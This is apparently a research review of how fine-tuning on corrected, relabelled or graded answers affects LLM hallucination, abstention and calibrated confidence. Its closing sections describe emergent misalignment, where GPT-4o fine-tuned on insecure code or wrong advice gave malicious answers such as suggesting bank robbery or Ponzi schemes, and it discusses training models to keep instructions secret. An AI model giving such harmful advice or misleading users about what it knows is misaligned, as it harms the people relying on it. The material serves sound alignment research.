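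Researchers tested this prediction separately from the truth of the answers, using the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on each of two datasets. In the first dataset, the desired answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar held-out questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C. The "unfamiliar" category was loose, since it included any question on which the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%.

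The TriviaQA test used open-ended questions and was closer to a real correction. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six of them were wrong. They then compared three ways of labelling the training questions.

| Training set | Labels on familiar questions | Labels on unfamiliar questions | As new questions become less familiar |
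|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Right answer | Right answer | The model gives more wrong answers |
| Matched "I don't know" | Right answer | "I don't know" | The model declines more often |
| Random "I don't know" | Right answer, or "I don't know" at random | Right answer, or "I don't know" at random | The model declines about as often as before |

The random set is the most informative of the three. It contained as many "I don't know" labels as the matched set, but the researchers assigned them without regard to what the model knew. The resulting model did decline to answer some questions, but whether it declined was unrelated to how familiar the question was. The matched set produced selective caution. So a developer who wants a more careful model has to put the labels on the questions that this particular model can't answer, rather than add them to the data in some general proportion.

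The same result is relevant when one model is trained on another's answers. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to make more things up, because ChatGPT knows more than it does. Goldberg adds that the small model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT declined them. In both cases, some of the training answers would not match what the small model knows.

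### When guessing pays

Rewards do not solve the problem by themselves. Kang and colleagues trained models with two reward schemes that differed in one number. In both, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer cost 3. Abstaining cost 3 points in one scheme and nothing in the other. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$$

The expected reward for answering is 5*p* − 3, where *p* is the probability of being correct. If the reward for abstaining is 0, answering is better only when *p* is above 0.6. If the reward for abstaining is −3, answering is better for any *p* above zero. A random guess among four letters has a *p* of 0.25 and an expected reward of −1.75, so it is worse than abstaining in the first case and better in the second.

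On both MMLU and TriviaQA, the models mostly answered familiar questions correctly under either scheme. As questions became less familiar, the models penalised for abstaining guessed at random more often, while those that could abstain without penalty did so more often. Both groups received the same penalty for mistakes, so penalising wrong answers does not make a model cautious if abstaining is penalised just as heavily.

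A developer can choose the break-even point. If abstaining lost 1 point in this scheme, answering would have a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *p* was above 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests has the same break-even point as this scheme has when abstaining loses no points.

Goldberg worried that a model that never says "I don't know" gives the reward nothing to strengthen. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from models they had already fine-tuned to abstain, 40% of the time on TriviaQA and 50% of the time on MMLU. The rewards then determined which questions the models abstained on.

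Reward models, which are trained to score responses and often replace human graders for long answers, can also make blind guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models on data in which the unfamiliar examples were either all true or all false. On new unfamiliar examples, the reward models tended to score everything as true or everything as false, depending on the training data. A reward model that rates unfamiliar claims as true will reward another model for inventing them.

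Their solution was to train the reward model on answers sampled from the pretrained model it was built on. That model tends to be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learns to give low scores to answers about them. The researchers compared it with a second reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5. With the first reward model, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with the second and 47% with supervised fine-tuning alone. For film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. The model trained with the first reward model stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so it did not improve simply by writing less. When asked about the old puppet series *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with the first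 reward model answered that it was a series of short films with puppets.

These experiments support the view well under the conditions tested. All of them used one 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for one task at a time. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. The experiments measured which answers the models gave and how often they abstained, so they provide little evidence about stated confidence. The held-out questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so it is unclear how far trained abstention carries over to new subjects.

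### What learning unknown facts does to known ones

Blind guessing happens on questions that a model can't answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how training a model on facts it didn't know affected what it already knew.

The researchers first sorted questions by how well the base model, PaLM 2-S, knew the answers. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" For each question, the researchers wrote ten prompts, each with four worked examples. With each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a question as unknown if none of these answers was right, as with "Where is Benedict located?", whose answer is Hubbard County. About 36% of the questions were unknown.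 They divided the rest into three groups: those where the most probable answer was always right, those where it was sometimes right, and those where only a random sample was ever right.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, always paired with the right answers. Models trained on a larger share were less accurate on held-out questions, however long the training lasted, but the drop was larger after longer training. The model learned the unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and including them lowered accuracy considerably.

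A simple equation describes the relationship:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_{\mathrm{kn}}\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|}+\beta_{\mathrm{unk}}\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The fitted values were 36.9 for $\beta_0$, 7.3 for $\beta_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and −8.3 for $\beta_{\mathrm{unk}}$. So each time the model learned unknown examples equal to another tenth of the dataset, its accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points.

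The losses included facts the model had known very well. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had always got right before, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on well-known facts.

Corrections are especially prone to this problem because a developer who collects a model's mistakes gets mostly facts that the model recalls unreliably or not at all. The effect of training on these facts depends on how well the model already recalls them. Training on facts that the model sometimes recalled gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always recalled. Facts that it recalled only in random samples did harm over long training, though less than facts it never recalled. Corrections can therefore help a model use facts it has already learned, but correcting a fact it has not learned risks making its other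 answers worse.

Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm extended to seven relations that were absent from the training data. Learning the locations of unknown places, for instance, made the model worse at naming founders. The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 on these relations, compared with −8.3 on the trained ones. The researchers took this as further support for Schulman's argument, since a habit of answering without knowledge would not be limited to one kind of question.

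They also took a dataset that was half known and half unknown and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model trained on the original data answered every question, with an accuracy of 43.0% at the early peak and 38.8% after 50 passes. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions at the peak and 55.6% after 50 passes, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points. The results as shares of all the test questions are as follows.

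| Labels on unknown questions | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Early peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Right answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the early peak, relabelling removed about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. This caution was selective, because a model that declined at random would still have been right on only 43% of the questions it answered. The selectivity appeared on questions not used in training. However, the cautious model gave fewer right answers in total.

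### Interference instead of habit

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the behavioural reading. The researchers, including Gekhman, who also worked on the earlier study, first reproduced the effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They trained the model on 8,000 facts that it always recalled and 8,000 that it never did. Its accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% while it learned the task format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the model was trained only on known facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11–12 points below the comparison that used only known facts.

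Three explanations could account for the loss. The model may have learned to answer even when it doesn't know, as Schulman's argument implies. It may have run out of capacity, so new facts displaced old ones. Or the new facts may have interfered with old facts about similar things, because the model represents similar things in similar ways.

To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same, and the model learned all of the new facts in both cases. If the model were acquiring a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should do similar damage. If it were running out of capacity to store facts, the damage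 should grow with the number of facts, regardless of the names.

Learning a million new facts about invented places with name-like names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by 0–4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of random identifiers. With 10,000 new facts, the loss of accuracy increased steadily with how closely the model's representations of the invented places, before training on the new facts, resembled those of real cities.

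| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss was nearly the same whether the answers the model learned about the places were real countries, invented countries or random codes.

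A simple model of memory explains the pattern. As in the account behind ROME, the model's memory links each subject's key *k* to an answer. Each answer *y* has a direction $u_y$ in the model's output. Learning a new fact with subject *j* and answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

$$\delta_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\cdot\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure overlap. The last factor determines which old facts the change reaches. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two keys overlap. Teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece barely affects Milan. Weight edits can interfere with neighbouring facts for the same reason.

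Under this account, the model forgets a fact when a competing answer becomes more likely than the right one. The risk rises with the total overlap between new and old keys, and falls the more strongly the model favored the right answer before training. Facts that the models recalled only some of the time should therefore show larger losses, and they did, dropping 18–21 points compared with 11–13 for well-known facts. So a model's prior confidence in a fact helps to predict whether the model will forget it.

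Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the training changes that confidence, but their account suggests how it might. If interference narrows the margin between the right answer and its rivals before it changes the answer, the token probability of some right answers should fall while the model still gives them. The model would then be less sure of things it knows, which is the opposite of selective caution. Once a rival becomes more probable than the right answer, the model could be as sure of the wrong answer as it was of the right one.

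### What each explanation covers

The two accounts conflict only in part, because they concern different questions. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model had always recalled. Kang's account of blind guessing describes what a model does when it has nothing to recall. It implies no change on familiar questions, so it could not have explained the 15-point loss. The random identifiers do, however, undermine Gekhman and colleagues' interpretation of their own results, which is that a habit of ungrounded answering spreads to facts the model knows.

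In another experiment from the newer study, researchers trained only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model saw the same 8,000 demonstrations of answering a question it couldn't answer, but it learned only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on well-known facts stayed at 93%. If those demonstrations caused the loss of accuracy, it should have occurred here too.

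The case against a learned habit has gaps. A code like "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like a real place, so a model could learn to invent countries for codes without doing so for names. A habit that depended on how the question looked would also grow stronger as the invented names became more realistic. The invented facts were all about where places are, so the experiment does not directly explain why learning locations made PaLM 2-S worse at naming founders. That effect was smaller, which fits interference, but a general habit could also have contributed to it.

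Interference explains only half of the relabelling result. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" removes the new facts that would interfere with the old ones, so accuracy holds steady through 50 passes. But interference doesn't explain why the model declines 41% of held-out questions, or why the same number of "I don't know" labels produces selective caution in one arrangement and blanket caution in another. Kang's account predicts both. It better explains how a correction changes behaviour on questions a model can't answer, while interference better explains the lost facts.

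### Fitting the training answers to the model

The two explanations imply different repairs. If the problem is forgetting, a developer can limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities depart from those of an earlier copy of itself. The decline in performance on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Because the method acts directly on token probabilities, it limits changes in one measure of confidence, at least on the training questions, but it does not teach a model to say "I don't know".

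Another option is to leave unknown facts out of the training data, but this has drawbacks too. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training only on well-known facts reduced accuracy on barely known ones from about 15–17% to 4–5%. Filtering also removes the examples that could teach a model to decline to answer.

For long answers, one label for the whole question is too coarse. A good reply to "Tell me about Paris" mixes facts that a model has learned well with details it may never have learned, and replacing the whole reply with "I don't know" would discard the facts it has learned. Uncertainty-aware instruction tuning (UNIT) estimates the model's uncertainty about each claim in a training answer, then changes the answer in one of two ways. UNIT-Cut deletes the uncertain claims and trains the model on what remains. UNIT-Ref keeps the full answer and adds a note at the end listing the uncertain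 claims.

UNIT-Cut trains the model to leave out unfamiliar details by default, which makes its answers more reliable but less informative. UNIT-Ref trains it to include those details and flag them, so the user keeps the information and is warned which parts to check. Both methods depend on a good estimate of what the model knows. If the estimate is poor, the cuts and warnings fall in the wrong places, much like the randomly placed "I don't know" labels on TriviaQA.

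## The view that graded mistakes teach a model to judge its own reliability

A developer can keep the model's wrong answer to the Boardwalk question, "the Stone Roses", and mark it incorrect instead of replacing it with "Oasis" or "I don't know". Training then teaches the model to predict such grades. On this view, a model already has some signal of when it is likely to be wrong, and training on grades connects that signal to the confidence it states. The signal exists for any question, so the training should make the model more cautious where it is likely to be wrong, even on subjects the training never covered.

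Two papers from 2022 shaped the approach. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the model's confidence. They also trained models to estimate from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, a skill they linked to self-knowledge. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a model to write its confidence next to its answer. They gave every question of the same type the same target confidence, so the model could have learned which types of question it usually gets wrong without learning to judge any single answer.

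### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, measured how many graded answers a model needs to learn to judge its own reliability. They graded answers that six open models gave to questions from 16 benchmarks, then trained each model to predict the grade from the question and the answer. On a version of MMLU without answer options, training on about 1,000 graded answers beat methods that need no training, such as asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Training on 20,000 was only slightly better.

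The estimates were also about as good in the social sciences as in other subjects, even though the training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences. On questions that have no answer, the trained models gave lower confidence than the untrained methods did.

However, the estimates for open-ended questions were worse when the researchers froze the model and trained only a small classifier on its last layer. Good results also required adjusting the model's internal processing through a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). The original model still writes the answers, and the adjusted copy only estimates whether they are correct. The user therefore gets a useful estimate, but the model writing the answers is no more cautious than before. Kapoor and colleagues leave building a single model that does both to future work.

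### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could predict its grades by checking each answer against what it knows, or by recognising the kinds of question it often gets wrong. To separate the two, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with other, incorrect ones but kept the original grades. The grades then had nothing to do with the answers shown, so only the questions could help predict them. The resulting estimates were about as good as those from the frozen classifier but much worse than those from normal training. Recognising difficult questions therefore explains a good part of the skill, but not all of it.

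One model can check another's answers, so checking doesn't require self-knowledge. Mistral 7B separated LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, took this further by training two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, each to predict its own and the other's success on MMLU questions. When they could see the answers, Qwen judged both models better, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When they could see only the questions, the two did about equally well. Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. Those two figures are weak evidence by themselves, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU right and a judge that always predicted success would score about as well.

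In a stronger result from the same work, Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight different models, and compared it with eight copies each trained on the answers of just one. The copy trained on all eight had an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. The researchers conclude that judging correctness is a skill a model learns from records of past performance, whichever model produced them, and doesn't depend on introspection. The skill carried over well to the answers of other models but less well to other datasets.

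Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models in their study agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a predictor trained on one model's successes would mostly be right about another's. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's internal state after it had read a question, then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own state now predicted its success about 5% better than another model's state did. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

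This test probably overstates self-knowledge. A classifier trained on the other model's internal state partly learns when that model succeeds, and on these questions the model under study fails whenever the other succeeds. But this bias doesn't easily explain the difference between facts and mathematics, because it applies to both. The difference is consistent with a model's internal state partly reflecting whether it has retrieved a fact.

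Most of what a model learns from its grades seems to be which questions are hard, and a smaller part is which questions this particular model can answer. If it learned only which questions are hard, it would become less confident on every question about an obscure first gig, including those it can answer correctly.

### Confidence targets from repeated sampling

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence in their own answers. They built the training data from the models' answers.

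For each question, they sampled ten answers. The most frequent one became the training answer, whether it was right or wrong, and the share of samples that agreed with it became the question's consistency score, *s*. They then took all the questions with the same score and worked out how often the most frequent answer was correct, *a*(*s*). The target confidence was

$$\hat c = a(s)+\varepsilon$$

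where $\varepsilon$ is random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, which keeps the model from learning a handful of fixed values. Models agree with themselves more often than they are right. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, agreement in eight samples out of ten might go with an accuracy of only 35%. If "the Stone Roses" came up eight times in ten and the same accuracy applied, the model would learn to write that the answer is the Stone Roses and that its confidence is about 0.35.

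Training on 800 to 2,000 questions per dataset was enough to produce large changes. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on one dataset, its ECE on held-out questions from that dataset fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. Its accuracy did not measurably change. Training on all three datasets together worked about as well. Steyvers and colleagues then tested the combined model on subjects it had not been trained on.

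| Test questions | In training? | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exams) | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
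| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

AUROC rose on all three new subjects, by 0.05 on average, so some selective caution carried over. Calibration improved less consistently, since ECE got better in medicine and law but worse on TruthfulQA.

The improvement on familiar subjects is larger partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, from both the training and test sets. This left a harder mix than the original benchmarks, and a model that always reports about 90% confidence scores especially badly on hard questions. Training on that mix may also lead a model to overestimate how often it will be wrong on other questions. That could explain the result on TruthfulQA, but so could overconfidence.

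Steyvers and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-4.1-mini to report the raw consistency score, with no reference to which answers were right. These versions separated right answers from wrong ones just as well, but their ECE was 0.27 higher. At least in this method, then, the grades set the general level of confidence, while the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from agreement among the model's samples, which can be measured without grading. This counts against the view that graded mistakes teach self-assessment.

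### Rating one answer and comparing two

If training improved a model's general ability to judge its own reliability, the model should do better on any task that uses that ability. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by showing models two questions and asking which one they were more likely to answer correctly. After training on such comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini did better on new ones from the same datasets. It improved at choosing the question on which its sampled answers agreed more (AUROC up 0.12) and, by a smaller margin, the one it went on to answer correctly (up 0.05).

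Neither kind of training helped with the other task. Training the model to compare questions did not improve the calibration of its stated confidence in single answers, and it made that confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training it to rate single answers did not make it better at comparing questions. Steyvers and colleagues take this to mean that the model learned two separate routines.

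On the three new subjects, training on both tasks at once raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence by a further 0.03 and lowered its ECE by a further 0.04, compared with training on ratings alone. Llama 3.1 70B made similar gains in rating but was worse at comparing than a version trained only to compare. So how broadly the skill applies depends on how varied the training is, and a developer who grades one kind of answer in one format can't assume the model's other expressions of confidence will improve.

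### What the trained confidence follows

Steyvers and colleagues built their targets from consistency, so their models predictably learned to report it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, removed that explanation by training models on accuracy directly. Ten open models learned to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics always differed from the training topics.

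Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Afterwards, a classifier attached to the trained model reached a correlation of 0.73. The researchers then compared its estimates with a second quantity, which measures how far a model's probabilities concentrate on one option:

$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. The result is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, right or wrong.

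On the medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed this concentration more closely (a correlation of 0.94) than accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence followed concentration again.

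Yax and colleagues found the same pattern across individual questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more the model's confidence reflected concentration instead of accuracy. Models also learned to follow concentration earlier in training. They suggest this is because a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth, and can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

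This limits how much caution a model can learn from graded mistakes. If a model sometimes answers "the Stone Roses" and sometimes names one of three other bands, training on unrelated questions may well lower its confidence in whichever band it names. If it answers "the Stone Roses" every time, its confidence will probably stay high after the same training, unless the graded questions included some very similar ones. This training is least able to catch the delusions that Xu and colleagues described, which are wrong answers given with high confidence, and these are the errors users most need it to catch. All ten models were fairly small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models that check their work may do better.

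### Evidence from inside the models

If training connects an existing signal to the model's output, the signal should be detectable before training, training should change little else, and altering the signal should alter the model's behaviour.

Some evidence for the first comes from a game in which a model can answer a question or delegate it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a version designed to discourage models from relying on surface cues of difficulty. After statistically controlling for those cues, the paper reports that the models' decisions to answer or delegate in most cases followed the uncertainty in their answers more closely than their self-reported confidence did.

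*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B, used this game for training. Even the pretrained model's stated confidence agreed better than chance with the spread of its probabilities over the answer options, and later training made the two agree more closely. Training the model only to answer or delegate also improved its stated confidence, although the training data contained no confidence scores. Steyvers and colleagues did not find this kind of transfer between rating and comparing, so it may depend on the pair of tasks. Changing the model's internal states along the relevant directions changed its stated confidence but left its accuracy largely the same. The study again measured stated confidence against the model's own uncertainty, so the results don't show that the model can detect errors it makes with high confidence.

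How much training has to change a model depends on how the model signals its uncertainty. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train one model to state a confidence score after its answer and another to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning. They then compared each model's internal states with the original's, layer by layer, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. The model that stated a score stayed close to 1 in every layer, and its output probabilities changed mainly at the digits of the score. The model that wrote the marker moved further from the original in each of the later layers.

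The calibration of stated confidence improved greatly (ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049) with hardly any internal reorganisation. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened an existing structure. The marker seems to have required a new internal state, so an existing signal doesn't explain every way a model can express doubt.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested the causal step most directly. They collected wrong answers that a model could recognise as wrong when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then let the model continue writing after its answer and checked whether it took the answer back. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did so for only 1.5–26% of these errors.

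To find out why, the researchers trained a probe on right and wrong answers to unrelated questions, and treated its output as the model's momentary belief in its answer. This belief was a good predictor of whether the model would retract the answer, but a poor predictor of whether the answer was correct. When the researchers shifted the internal state towards disbelief, the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones, while shifting it towards belief brought retractions close to zero.

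Yang and Jia then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The model retracted 85% of its errors on new questions from one of their two datasets, up from 26%. The same shifts in internal state, computed from the original model, still controlled its behaviour, and the probe's readings matched the facts more closely. The training had used the existing link between belief and retraction and made the belief more accurate.

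However, the share of retractions on that dataset that took back a correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. The tests also used the same kinds of question as the training, so they don't show that the more accurate beliefs extend to other subjects. Belief in this sense also isn't the same as confidence, since Yang and Jia found that a model's uncertainty predicted its retractions much less well than its beliefs did.

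### A grade in place of the right answer

None of these methods shows the model the right answer to a question it got wrong. Yang and Jia add a verdict to the error, and Steyvers and colleagues add a number. An ordinary correction supplies the right answer and leaves out the error. A developer who fine-tunes a model on "Oasis" knows that its earlier answer, "the Stone Roses", was wrong, but the training data contains only the question and the right answer, just as it would if the model had been right all along. If the view in this section is correct, such a correction can't teach the model anything about its own reliability.

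Supplying unknown facts gives a model practice at guessing and interferes with facts it already knows. Grading also avoids both problems, which fits the stable accuracy in Steyvers and colleagues' results. But accuracy can still fall. When Guo and colleagues tried two supervised methods of teaching a model to state its confidence, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.5% to 21–22%.

One possible reason for such losses is that the wrong answers stay in the training text. Training a model to write "the Stone Roses" with a confidence of 0.35 also trains it to write "the Stone Roses". The problem is worse for models that write out long reasoning, because they would be trained on pages of faulty argument to learn one low number at the end.

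Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, designed a method called CalibSFT to prevent this. It samples 50 responses to each training question and gives response *i* the target

$$c_i^*=\lambda q_x+(1-\lambda)z_i$$

where $q_x$ is the share of the 50 responses that were correct, $z_i$ is 1 if this response was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the model solves a problem in 10 of 50 attempts, each correct attempt gets a target of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.1. The average over all 50 is still 0.2, the model's true success rate. Unlike the targets of Steyvers and colleagues, these depend on the grade of the individual response.

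The loss then treats the two parts of a response differently:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\!\left[-\frac{1}{|T_{r,a}|}\sum_{t\in T_{r,a}}\log \pi(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\!\left[-\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\log \pi(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each response token, given the question *x* and the tokens before it. The first term covers the reasoning and answer tokens, $T_{r,a}$, and averages only over correct responses. The second covers the tokens that state the confidence, $T_c$, and averages over all responses. The model therefore learns to put a low number after its wrong solutions without learning to reproduce them. Dividing by the number of tokens in each part keeps the long reasoning from outweighing the short confidence score, and setting $\beta$ to 0.5 gives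 the two terms equal weight.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in this way, mainly to prepare it for later training with rewards that score confidence. Used alone, the method lowered the average ECE on mathematics benchmarks from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On eight benchmarks of trivia and general reasoning, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC dropped from 0.657 to 0.612. Outside mathematics, then, the model became less overconfident on average but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which is closer to a general drop in confidence than to caution about the answers it was likely to get wrong.

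## The view that training on errors changes the model's character

A language model can write like a careful person or a boastful one, because its training text includes both. On this view, training on particular answers also shifts which kind of speaker the model imitates. Training it to state flatly, and falsely, that the Stone Roses played the first gig at the Boardwalk would make it write a little more like someone who states falsehoods flatly. Schulman's argument about guessing predicts a change mainly on questions the model can't answer, whereas a change of speaker should affect its answers on every subject. The model would also become overconfident or cautious in general, rather than cautious only where it is likely to be wrong, because a character trait contains no information about which answers are wrong.

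### Examples as evidence about a speaker

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, give the clearest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. They predict that training a model on an answer to a question will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way.

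In the notation of probability, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

Here *c* is a character, *x* a question and *y* the answer in the training data. Suppose a dishonest character is ten times as likely as an honest one to give a certain kind of answer. Three such answers would multiply the odds that the character is dishonest by a thousand. This would explain how a few narrow examples could have a wide effect. However, training adjusts weights in small steps and need not follow Bayes' rule.

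One piece of evidence for this view is that the effect of training on errors depends on context. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request is evidence only that the model follows instructions.

Marks and colleagues also apply the idea to models that claim not to know something. If a developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret, they recommend training it to answer that it can't say, because "I don't know" would be a lie and training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie. The same reasoning applies when developers use "I don't know" as a correction. That answer is honest when the model can't answer the question, but training the model to give it when it does know the answer should make the model less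 honest. Kang and colleagues trained a model with randomly placed "I don't know" labels, but they measured how often it declined to answer and not whether it became less honest, so the prediction remains untested. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the idea explains.

### Wrong advice in one field

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. To find the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They generated a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one for each request, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time.

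Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, meaning that it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same requests did not have this effect.

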